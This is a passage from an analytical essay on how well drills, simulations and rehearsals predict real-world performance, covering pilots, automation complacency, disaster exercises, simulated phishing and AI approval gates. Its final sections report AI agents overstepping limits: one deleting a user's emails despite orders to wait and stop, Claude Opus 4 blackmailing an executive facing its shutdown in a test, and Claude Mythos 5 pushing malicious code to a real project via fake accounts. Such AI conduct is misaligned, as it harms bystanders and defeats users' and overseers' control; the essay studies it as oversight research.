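While flying, the pilots also listened to a series of numbers and pressed a button once for each odd number and twice for each even one. The more startled they said they had been, the more slowly they responded. Surprise was not significantly associated with response speed.

This doesn't contradict the stall experiment, because sorting numbers measures a pilot's spare attention, whereas recovering from the stall depended on understanding what the aircraft was doing. A surprised pilot may think at normal speed about the wrong problem. The finding on startle is more worrying for rehearsals, because threat is the hardest thing to reproduce in a safe exercise. If fear slows people down, a calm rehearsal will make them look quicker than they would be in a real emergency.

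Experts disagree about how much startle matters in practice. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) writes in *Startle Effect Management*, a report for Europe's aviation regulator, that startle and surprise have played a key part in a significant number of accidents. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the American regulator, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) judge that startle alone has a small effect at best and advise against building training around it. Both could be right if surprise, rather than startle, causes most of the harm.

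NLR and the airline KLM developed a technique for recovering from either reaction. Each pilot first relaxes, for instance by breathing deeply and pushing back into the seat. They then say aloud what they can see, hear, feel and smell before considering what the problem might be and how far they can trust their information. Forty KLM pilots volunteered for the training in 2016. In the simulator, those who applied the technique became better at gathering information after an unexpected event, and they rated the course highly.

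The researchers later asked the pilots what had happened on real flights. According to Hancock and colleagues, the pilots said after the course that they planned to use the technique, but only a small percentage did so when something unexpected happened. (Hancock and colleagues say 19 pilots were trained, less than half of NLR's figure.) They suggest that the course was too short, that the pilots' fellow crew members hadn't taken it, and that the technique wasn't part of the airline's standard procedures.

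Like the nurses in Sydney with their double-checks, the pilots could carry out a procedure in an exercise but seldom did so at work. Testing their skill in the simulator would not have detected this, however realistic the simulator, because they had the skill. Asking them what they intended to do would have been misleading.

It is even harder to find out whether such training prevents accidents. Hancock and colleagues cite trainers at the airline Luxair, who observe that accidents and near misses are now so rare that a better programme could hardly reduce them further.

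### When the automation is usually right

Unlike a surprised pilot, a supervisor who isn't looking may not know that anything has happened. People can start to check an automated system less carefully when it has usually been right, which psychologists call automation complacency. Unlike alert fatigue, it can develop even if the system never issues an alert.

In the standard experiment, from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do three tasks at once on a computer in 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed fuel in a set of tanks and watched a panel of engine gauges. An automated system corrected most of the faults on the gauges, and the volunteers had to catch the ones it missed.

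There were 16 faults every ten minutes. The automation always corrected 14 of them for some volunteers and nine for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers whose automation varied caught about 82% of the faults it missed, compared with about 33% for those whose automation was constant. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch. They were very efficient at catching faults the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. So people could see the faults, but they missed them when they had two other jobs to do and the automation gave them no reason to keep checking.

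It helps to split the catch rate into two parts:

catch rate = share of dangerous cases inspected × share of inspected cases caught.

If everyone in the first experiment was equally good at recognising a fault once they looked at it, people with constant automation looked in time only about 40% as often as the others (33 ÷ 82). Reviewers who have nothing else to do during a rehearsal will nearly always look in time, so the rehearsal mainly measures how well they recognise faults. This may help to explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers.

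An organisation could also use the formula to make better forecasts, by measuring the second part in a rehearsal and estimating the first from ordinary work, such as how often reviewers open the file that a request refers to. If reviewers catch 90% of dangerous requests when they look, but open the file for only 30% of requests, the forecast is that they will catch 27%. This is a cautious estimate, because the true figure will be higher if reviewers open files mainly when a request seems suspicious.

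Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice can't overcome it. They link complacency to automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. Someone with this bias may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or may do something wrong because the machine recommended it. They found that this bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions did not prevent it.

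### Months without a fault

Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment missed two faults every ten minutes, making it too unreliable to run an aircraft or a payment system. Participants were nevertheless checking poorly within half an hour, and people at work may supervise far more reliable systems for months.

A short rehearsal can't reproduce that experience. Suppose an AI agent makes one dangerous request in 1,000 and a reviewer sees 100 requests a day. The reviewer will meet a dangerous one about every ten working days. A half-day rehearsal at the true rate would include 50 requests, and 19 times out of 20 none of them would be dangerous. To measure whether the reviewer catches dangerous requests, the organisation might plant ten among the 50, but the reviewer would discover within the hour that this agent is often wrong.

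A simple formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how far apart the two experiences are. It estimates the chance that the next request is dangerous as

(dangerous requests seen + 1) ÷ (all requests seen + 2).

After 5,000 requests without a problem, or ten weeks' work, the estimated chance of a problem is 0.02%. After the rehearsal, it is 11 ÷ 52, or 21%, about a thousand times as high. People don't calculate like this, but anyone who learns from experience will expect far more trouble in the rehearsal. Even people who are looking for danger, such as airport screeners, also miss a larger share of it when it is rare.

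Reviewers don't forget those ten weeks when a rehearsal starts, though. They may handle the first planted request as they would on an ordinary day, but by the tenth they have learned to be careful. An organisation could therefore score the first request separately. That score would reflect ordinary work better than an average over all ten, but a precise figure would require many reviewers, since each can be caught off guard only once.

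Long experience is also a poor guide when the system changes. Tan and colleagues describe "silent reliability degradation", in which automation gets worse without any sign. The operator has to infer the change from a few scattered errors, partly due to chance, while still doing the job. An AI agent could get worse in this way after its underlying model is updated.

Suppose the agent in the example starts making one dangerous request in 100 instead of one in 1,000. A reviewer who inspects every tenth request and recognises 80% of the dangerous ones they inspect will take more than 12 working days, on average, to notice one. About a dozen others will have gone through by then. A rehearsal held before the update would not reveal this, because the reviewer's skill hasn't changed.

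### Is it a mistake to check less?

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that such terms replace one label with another. An investigator sees that an operator missed a fault, concludes that the operator was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. If the only evidence of complacency is the failure it is supposed to explain, no observation could prove the explanation wrong.

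Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can define and measure these concepts independently of accidents. The 1993 experiment partly supports this. In it, the automation's behaviour predicted who would miss more faults, and that prediction could have failed, as it did when the gauges were the only task. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is stronger after an accident, when nobody has compared the operator with anyone else. Blaming a failed rehearsal on complacent reviewers does not explain the failure until the organisation finds out what they looked at and what they skipped.

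Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a different objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). Nobody can watch everything, so a sensible supervisor checks a reliable system less often than an unreliable one, and will sometimes miss a fault as a result. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove that, a researcher would have to show that the supervisor checked less often than they should have.

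How often someone should check depends on the costs. Suppose that inspecting a request takes $2 worth of a reviewer's time and reveals 80% of dangers. Inspection is then worthwhile if

chance of danger × 0.8 × loss from a miss > $2.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, inspection pays only when the loss from a dangerous request exceeds $2,500. In a rehearsal where one in ten is dangerous, the threshold is $25. A rational reviewer could therefore inspect every request in the rehearsal and hardly any at work.

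Moray and Inagaki's argument applies to the 1993 experiment too. A missed fault had no consequences for the volunteers outside the laboratory, and they had two other jobs to do, so it is hard to say how much checking would have been right. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) addressed the objection more directly. They gave engineering students an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and worked out which readings a student had to check to verify each diagnosis. Students skipped some of these checks, though those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training skipped fewer.

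That last finding qualifies the conclusion that practice doesn't help. Practice with a system that always works may only confirm that checking is a waste of time, whereas a few wrong diagnoses give people a reason to check. This supports planting errors in ordinary work, as airports do with fake weapons.

The dispute over the word matters less for forecasting than for deciding what to do. Reviewers' catch rate will be lower at work than in a rehearsal full of faults, whether they check less because they are careless or because they have correctly judged that faults are rare. But if sparse checking is rational, telling reviewers to be more careful is pointless, and the organisation should make checks easier or send reviewers fewer and riskier requests.

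### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and taking over if the system made a mistake.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The operator looked up about a second before the crash.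 The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down.

The operator had been looking at a phone on and off throughout the trip. The Safety Board gave this as the probable cause, and listed among the contributing factors that Uber supervised its operators poorly and failed to address automation complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel might object that "complacency" adds nothing once we know about the phone and where the operator was looking. The term does at least raise a question about the system, which is whether the operator would have watched a programme on a phone if the car had made a serious mistake every five minutes.

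Few reviewers at approval gates have more at stake than the Tempe operator did. A mistake could kill someone, and the operator later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge of endangerment. Knowing the risks in general did not keep the operator's eyes on the road. High stakes can make people more careful about a danger they have noticed, but they do little to keep people watching for one during hours when nothing happens. The Tempe case is therefore a reason to doubt that real losses will make reviewers more attentive at work than in a rehearsal.

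One crash can't show how often such operators look away, and this one is well known because it ended so badly. If instructors had taken the same operator to a test track for an hour and sent dummies into the road, the operator would very likely have braked for most of them. That rehearsal would have accurately measured how well the operator could react while paying attention, but it could have misled Uber about how the operator would behave on a real drive.

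Uber had better evidence in the recordings from a camera that filmed the operator inside the car. The company could have reviewed them at any time, but the Safety Board found that it rarely did. A manager who watched a few random hours of ordinary driving would have learned how often operators looked at the road, with no need to stage an emergency. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one the previous autumn, so there was no colleague to notice the phone.

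## Emergency exercises and the emergencies that followed

A city that fears a catastrophic flood has to rely on exercises to test its response, because it has no routine equivalent to observe, whereas Uber could have watched its operators on ordinary drives. An organisation that wants to know what will happen after a reviewer escalates a request also has to rely on exercises. Escalation protects people only if the message reaches someone with the authority to act and that person acts in time.

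### What each kind of exercise tests

In a tabletop exercise, people sit together and talk through an imaginary crisis. Organisers move the story along with prepared messages called injects, such as an email announcing that hackers have stolen customer data. A tabletop usually takes a few hours or days and needs little more than pen and paper, according to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda et al., 2024).

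In a functional exercise, people perform their roles in real time, often from the command centre they would use in an emergency. Organisers usually simulate the movement of staff and equipment, as the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types* explains. In a full-scale exercise, ambulances actually drive, staff treat volunteers who play casualties, and several agencies have to work together.

Suppose a night-shift reviewer sees an AI agent's request to delete a company's backups and isn't sure whether to allow it. The three exercises would test different parts of what should happen next.

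| Step | Tabletop | Functional | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Know whom to tell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reach that person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decide under time pressure | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out the decision | No | Simulated | Yes |

In a tabletop exercise, the reviewer can say "I'd call the head of security", and the group accepts the answer without testing it. A functional exercise might show that the head of security's phone is off at night, and a full-scale exercise might show that nobody on duty has the password needed to stop the agent. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) gives a similar example from hospitals, where staff who only pretend to fetch a key or turn on the water in a decontamination tent during an exercise may discover in a real disaster that they don't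 know how.

The first step, noticing the emergency, is the hardest to test because people at an emergency exercise already know there is one. Airline pilots' predictable drills have the same weakness. Testing this step requires an unannounced drill, which has its own risks.

### How little the reviews could find about real emergencies

Skryabina et al. (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises and concluded that participants gained knowledge and confidence. It was unclear whether these gains lasted or led to a better response. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, still described the effect of exercises on real emergencies as "an underdeveloped area of research".

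Hardly any evidence from real incidents supports even full-scale exercises, the most expensive kind. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) found 20 studies published between 2001 and 2021. Fifteen measured what people or organisations had learned, and seven asked participants for their reactions. Only one examined what responders did and what happened to the casualties in a real incident, a shooting at a school in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, six months after a full-scale exercise.

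Strategic Operations, a training vendor, calls the preparation "critical for the success" of that response. That may well be true, but we can't tell from one response how the same people would have managed without the preparation.

Researchers sometimes praise exercises more than their evidence supports. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, write that there is "no doubt" of their value, although the evaluations in the 29 papers they reviewed were mostly based on questionnaires, debriefs and exams. Ledbury and colleagues, who found no randomised trials among 22 papers, are more careful and call the advantage of exercises in real emergencies "almost impossible to quantify".

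They did find that exercises and real disasters expose similar problems, such as missing equipment, broken communications and confusion over roles. That gives some support to using exercises to find faults. But nearly every disaster involves some communication failure, so a match this general is weak evidence.

Research on cybersecurity exercises is thinner still. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and reviewed 14. Three of the 14 dealt with assessing participants, and one of those described a tool that could produce a score. Observers rated trainees' actions on five qualities, including timeliness and accuracy, at each stage from observing a problem to acting on it. Six papers discussed whether the exercise had worked, but none reported a specific research method for finding out.

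No published study seems to link scores in emergency exercises to performance in later incidents, and such a study would be hard to run. Detecting a correlation of 0.3, roughly what the better studies of screeners and doctors found, would take about 85 organisations that have had both an exercise and a real emergency. If one hospital in 50 has a major incident each year, researchers would have to follow 425 hospitals for ten years. The hospitals would also need to run comparable exercises, and researchers would have to score the real incidents in the same way.

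### Two months before the Manchester bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Health services in the city had held two mass-casualty exercises that March. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people about a disaster with around 400 casualties. Exercise Socrates simulated a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport in real time, with 187 casualties. Both used a new plan that set in advance how many injured people each hospital would receive.

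Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain that year, nearly all of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise were more satisfied with their own training than the 50 who had not, but the two groups gave almost the same average rating to their own response (4.06 and 3.94). They also gave similar ratings to coordination, communication and equipment.

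A survey of this size could have missed a modest benefit, or one that spread from one group to the other, because some of those who had practised guided colleagues who hadn't. Still, Skryabina and colleagues overstate their case when they call the study "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, since it consists of responders' own opinions.

The 21 interviews are more informative, because they describe decisions that changed. One clinician had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and did so on the night. The new distribution plan worked, but it was still in draft, and another interviewee said commanders would not have used it without the confidence they gained from Socrates.

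Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Only five of the 13 who attended the Elsa tabletop exercise said the same about it. People who practise a task may benefit more than those who discuss it, although Elsa was mainly for commanders and Socrates was more useful to hospital staff. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations*, a 2025 review by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, suggests that exercises like Socrates, which used a simulation kit in place of volunteer casualties, offer many of the learning benefits of a full-scale exercise at much lower cost.

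One person who had practised still panicked for the first couple of minutes, until they found the card listing their duties and "fell into training mode". They couldn't say whether it would have gone as well six months after the exercise.

Outside the hospitals, the response was much worse. The public inquiry into the attack found that the fire service took more than two hours to reach the scene, partly because the police officer coordinating the first response had not kept the other services informed. A counter-terrorism exercise a year before the attack had exposed the same weakness.

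### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 more than 300 officials spent eight days planning for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam, which flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later Hurricane Katrina flooded the city. A US Senate committee's report on the response, *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), includes a chapter on the exercise, titled *Hurricane Pam*.

Exercises normally test an existing plan, but Pam's organisers had only weeks to prepare, so they used the exercise to write one. To save money, they also dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm. By August 2004 they had a 120-page draft, but the follow-up sessions fell behind schedule. Organisers postponed one because the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) couldn't find $15,000 for travel.

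| Problem foreseen | State of planning before Katrina | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuing people from floodwater | Rescuers would leave people on high ground, and others would take them to medical sites | Rescuers saved thousands, but left many for days without food, water or transport |
| Treating those rescued | Three medical staging areas | Two received patients |
| Moving people out after the storm | A timeline calling for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers 50 hours before landfall | No level of government arranged the buses |
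| Evacuating flooded hospitals | No solution | Floodwater trapped patients |

The bus failure is the most instructive because everyone involved knew about the problem beforehand. At a workshop in July 2005, participants judged that planning for transporting people was less than 10% complete. New Orleans's emergency chief told them the city had reserved buses but lacked drivers. A FEMA official thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. A contractor delivered the draft transport plan two days before Katrina arrived.

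The exercise was good at finding faults, and officials used some of what they learned. FEMA staff read the Pam documents through the night before landfall and found federal tasks that nobody had started. But officials still needed money, contracts and drivers to fix the faults they found. The House Select Committee found that officials had only partly applied Pam's lessons.

Pam's scenario had 67,000 deaths, while Katrina killed between 1,400 and 1,800 people, depending on the count. This gap is hardly a failure of the exercise, since the figure came from the designers' assumptions about the storm and nothing the participants did could have changed it. Comparing an exercise's story with the later disaster mostly tests the designers' assumptions. A better test is whether the people who failed in the exercise failed in the same way later.

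### Exercises before Covid-19

Britain rehearsed a pandemic in October 2016. Exercise Cygnus involved about 950 people over three days and simulated the seventh week of a severe influenza outbreak. Its official report concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It also warned that social care would struggle to take in patients discharged from hospitals.

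The government acted on some of this. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation that became a basis for the Coronavirus Act of 2020. But social care was not ready. In the spring of 2020, hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without first testing them for the virus.

The choice of influenza also limited what officials could learn from Cygnus. They were rehearsing the seventh week of a flu pandemic, so they had little reason to practise mass testing or contact tracing, which became central in 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Alice, a smaller and much less well-known exercise in February 2016, had dealt with a coronavirus and raised quarantine and contact tracing.

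The United States held an influenza exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In the scenario, travellers brought the virus from China and 586,000 Americans died. The Department of Health and Human Services found that federal agencies were confused about who was in charge, that states didn't know how to request supplies, and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. All three problems recurred within months, in the COVID-19 pandemic. The department had hardly any time to fix them, so their recurrence is weaker evidence of unwillingness to learn than the failures in New Orleans are.

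These cases are famous because a disaster followed. Suppose governments hold 200 large exercises in a decade, and each has a 5% chance of resembling a later emergency. About ten will resemble one, and journalists will write about those. The other 190 may have found just as many real faults, or given false reassurance about dangers that never arrived, but nobody will check. To learn how often exercises predict real problems, someone would have to record the findings of every exercise before any emergency and follow them all up.

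Such a list would also show whether organisations fix the faults they find. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* argues that tabletops help only if people implement the recommendations. Thirteen of the 22 papers that Ledbury and colleagues reviewed reported actions taken or planned. If a fault is still there a year after an exercise, it is easy to predict that it will cause trouble in a real emergency.

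### Hawaii's false missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, during a drill, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, with the words "This is not a drill". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated and published its *Report and Recommendations, Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, January 13, 2018 False Alert* (2018) that April.

A night-shift supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced exercise just as the day shift took over. Posing as the military, the supervisor phoned the day shift and played a recorded warning. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer didn't hear or didn't understand that it was a test and chose the live alert from a menu.

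The software then asked the officer to confirm. According to the FCC's investigators, the prompt used the same wording for tests and live alerts. Citibank's warning had a similar defect. The Hawaii prompt was even less useful, because the officer wanted to send a live alert and would presumably have confirmed a clearer prompt too.

Next TV's *FCC* describes the preliminary findings, when investigators were unsure whether the officer had thought the missile was real or had picked the wrong option by accident. In their final report, they accepted that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

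Only one person in Hawaii held the false belief, unlike at Citibank. The others on duty understood that it was an exercise, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). A rule requiring a second person to approve each alert would therefore very likely have stopped this one, and the agency introduced such a rule afterwards.

The agency posted its first public denial on social media at 8:20, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system itself. Staff knew almost at once that the alert was false, but the drill had rehearsed only how to send an alert, and the agency had no plan for retracting one. An hour's tabletop discussion would have exposed this gap if anyone had thought to ask what to do after sending an alert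 by mistake.

The exercise's only useful evidence of how staff would respond to a real missile came from the officer who mistook the drill for an attack. That officer sent the warning within minutes, as the state would have wanted in a real attack. The colleagues who recognised the drill knew there was no threat, so their responses showed only how they behave in drills.

The FCC advised agencies to stop using "this is not a drill" in exercises. This makes exercises safer but easier to recognise, so they are a poorer guide to how people respond when they believe a threat is real. Anthropic's test of permission prompts avoided this trade-off between safety and realism because even a tester who was deceived could do no harm. Hawaii's agency could have had the same protection by running its drills on a copy of the software that was not connected to anyone's phone.

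### Simulated phishing

Real missile attacks and hurricanes are too rare to provide many comparisons, but criminals send phishing emails every day, trying to make the reader click a link or hand over a password. Many employers test their staff with imitations of these emails. Employees usually know that such tests happen but not when, as with fake weapons in baggage. An employee who reports a suspicious message to the security team is escalating it.

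Keeping the test secret takes some planning, because people warn one another. For *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), researchers sent more than 13,000 simulated messages over 12 months. They randomly divided employees into 30 groups so that close colleagues were less likely to get the same message at the same time, and never sent anyone the same template twice.

For their 2025 study, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in a message about updating an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked the link in a message about a change to the vacation policy. The organisation could therefore have reported a failure rate of 2% or 31%, depending on which message it chose.

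That makes a single click rate nearly useless for level prediction, because an employer would have to know which messages real attackers will send, and attackers will send whatever works. It is also doubtful that all of the 30.8% who clicked made a bad decision by ordinary standards. A genuine notice about vacation might have attracted just as many clicks, which would mean the employees could barely tell the two apart and were willing to read about their holidays. An employer could find out by counting clicks on comparable genuine messages, which would give the equivalent of a false-alarm rate.

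For many attacks the average matters less than it seems, because the attacker needs only one victim. If each person has a 1.8% chance of clicking and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients clicks is

1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 84%.

Even the least tempting phishing message would probably fool someone in a medium-sized office. The organisation then depends on how soon somebody reports it and how quickly the security team responds. A drill can measure both, and they should depend less on which subject the attacker chooses than the click rate does.

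Simulated phishing is not much better for ranking people. If employees differ about as much as airport screeners did, ten messages a year would give a reliability of only about 0.2, so most of the variation between employees' scores would be due to luck. An employee who got the vacation message in a busy week could look careless beside one who got the password message. This matters for employers who discipline repeat clickers.

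Many programmes also show a training page to anyone who clicks. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had training failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who hadn't. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier study of a large company, half of the employees saw a voluntary training page if they clicked. By the end, 801 people in that half had clicked on two or more messages, compared with 647 in the other half. The difference is too large to be chance, but nobody knows why the page led more people to click again. Perhaps it reassured them that the company was looking after them.

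Other kinds of training may do better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a 2017 field study in which mindfulness training made people less susceptible than extra training in rules did. It also lists a 2021 field study by Abbasi and colleagues, who recorded 49,373 interactions with phishing websites by 1,278 employees over a year and built a model to predict who was susceptible. When they used the model to decide which warnings to show, employees made transactions on such sites three to six times less often than comparison groups. This suggests that susceptibility is partly predictable, but a person's score on a handful of simulated emails is a much cruder predictor than a model of how people deal with phishing sites.

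None of this shows whether the employees who fail simulated tests are the ones whom real criminals deceive. Many companies keep records of both and could check, though victims don't always report what happened and some never find out they were deceived.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Governments and research institutes have begun to hold exercises about AI emergencies, mostly tabletops. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two with companies and foreign governments, described in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The first looked at how participants would share information about an AI security incident. According to SecurityWeek, CISA planned the second to test a draft playbook based on the first. It published the playbook in January 2025. This is a sensible way to find faults, because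 a second exercise can show whether the fixes work. But CISA's account describes what participants learned and gives no score to compare with a later real incident.

Other exercises have focused on decisions at the top of government. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario developed at the research organisation RAND. Participants played members of the committee that advises the US president on national security. They diagnosed the crisis, discussed options their staffs presented and recommended a response. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, participants also played government officials, but they had ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company.

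The ambiguity is valuable because participants must decide whether there is an emergency. In most exercises, that has already been decided. RAND also ran its scenario four times instead of the usual once, which helps identify the source of a mistake. A mistake made by all four groups probably comes from the situation or the available plans, while one made by a single group may come from the people in it.

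Both exercises, however, begin after senior officials have learned of the problem. In a real incident, an engineer or reviewer would first have to notice something odd and persuade a manager that it was serious, and the manager would then have to decide whether to call the government. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that AI companies' safety frameworks do not agree on how to escalate risks, and that no clear thresholds exist for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

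An AI company could test the lower part of the chain fairly cheaply. At three in the morning, without warning the staff on duty, it could plant a convincing but harmless alarm in the system that monitors its agents, and time how long word takes to reach someone with the authority to shut them down. Hawaii's experience suggests disconnecting the shutdown button during the drill and having a tested way to tell everyone that the alarm was false.

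## Whether AI agents behave the same on harmless and real targets

A drill like that tests the people around an AI agent, but an approval gate also depends on whether the agent stops to ask for approval, because people can refuse only the requests that reach them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, found that an agent that had asked reliably in a trial failed to ask when it handled her real email.

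Yue was using OpenClaw, an agent that ran on her own computer, to tidy her inbox. Willison (2026) quotes her account. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages anyway. She messaged it three times from her phone in about two minutes to tell it to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

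Yue had, in effect, rehearsed the routine for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. It worked there, and she wrote afterwards that this had made her overconfident. By her account, the important difference was size. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the agent replaces earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to wait.

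This is her own diagnosis of a single failure, but nothing in it suggests that the agent acted differently because the emails mattered. A toy inbox as large as the real one might well have exposed the fault. More trials on the small inbox would not have helped, because forty trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about 7% only for inboxes too small to trigger compaction.

Yue's gate was also weaker than Claude Code's permission prompts, because it was only a sentence in the agent's instructions. When separate software holds back each action until the user answers, the agent can't skip the question by losing the instruction. Yue recognised the problem within minutes but could not intervene from her phone, so she had only the first of Gaube and colleagues' two requirements for an overseer, understanding and control. A rehearsal should therefore include an order to stop, given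 from wherever the user is likely to be.

### What a model says about being tested

Yue's agent apparently failed for a mechanical reason. Rehearsals have a further problem if agents act differently because they recognise that a target is harmless. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition or stated belief that it is being tested, could bias a rehearsal in either direction. A model that treats its target as fake may do things it would not do to a real one, which would make the agent look more dangerous than it is. The agent would look safer than it is if the model behaved unusually well because it identified the exercise as a test of its conduct.

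Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) includes an early attempt to measure whether a model behaves differently when it believes a situation is real. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional firm, where emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model was also instructed to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

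Anthropic sorted the runs afterwards by what the model had written, rather than assigning it a belief, so the figures don't establish that tests hide most of the danger. The same figures could arise if the belief had no effect at all. For example, the model might settle on blackmail in 71 of 200 runs for unrelated reasons. If it then writes "real" in 66 of those 71 runs and in 54 of the other 129, the blackmail rate will be 55% among the "real" runs and 6% among the "test" runs. Anthropic raised this possibility itself, warning that the model may be more likely to call a scenario real while it is planning blackmail.

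The situation was also fictional in every run. The experiment compared two descriptions of one harmless target, and a real target might have produced a different rate from either.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally involved real targets in exercises where a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity were off. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), that model acted outside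 the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%.

The instructions for some of the exercises mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with such instructions. Like Yue's toy inbox, an exercise without this mistake might not have revealed the behaviour.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, then used fake accounts to push for its acceptance. The maintainer's role was like that of a reviewer at an approval gate. Another developer noticed that the code was malicious and warned about it, and the project never accepted it. The code was caught under real conditions, but partly because of a bystander whom a rehearsal of the gate would probably have left out.

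Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that false description explained the attack. They restarted the model from a compaction summary made just before it submitted the code. The original summary had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so they first replaced these with neutral terms. They then added up to 16 explicit or implicit statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. A simulator produced all the responses, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

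Because the researchers controlled what information each run contained, they could test its effect, which Anthropic's comparison from 2025 could not do. The information made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 statements in place, it continued in every one of 25 runs, so the true rate under those conditions is probably above 89%. (They counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts.)

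When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. The prohibition had far more effect than the facts about who would be harmed, although it was added to those facts and might have had less effect alone. For an approval gate, this favours a plain rule about which actions need approval over trusting an agent to work out which ones could hurt somebody. The model still ignored the prohibition in 12% of runs, though it might do so less often if the order came from the user, as it normally would, rather than from the model's own summary.

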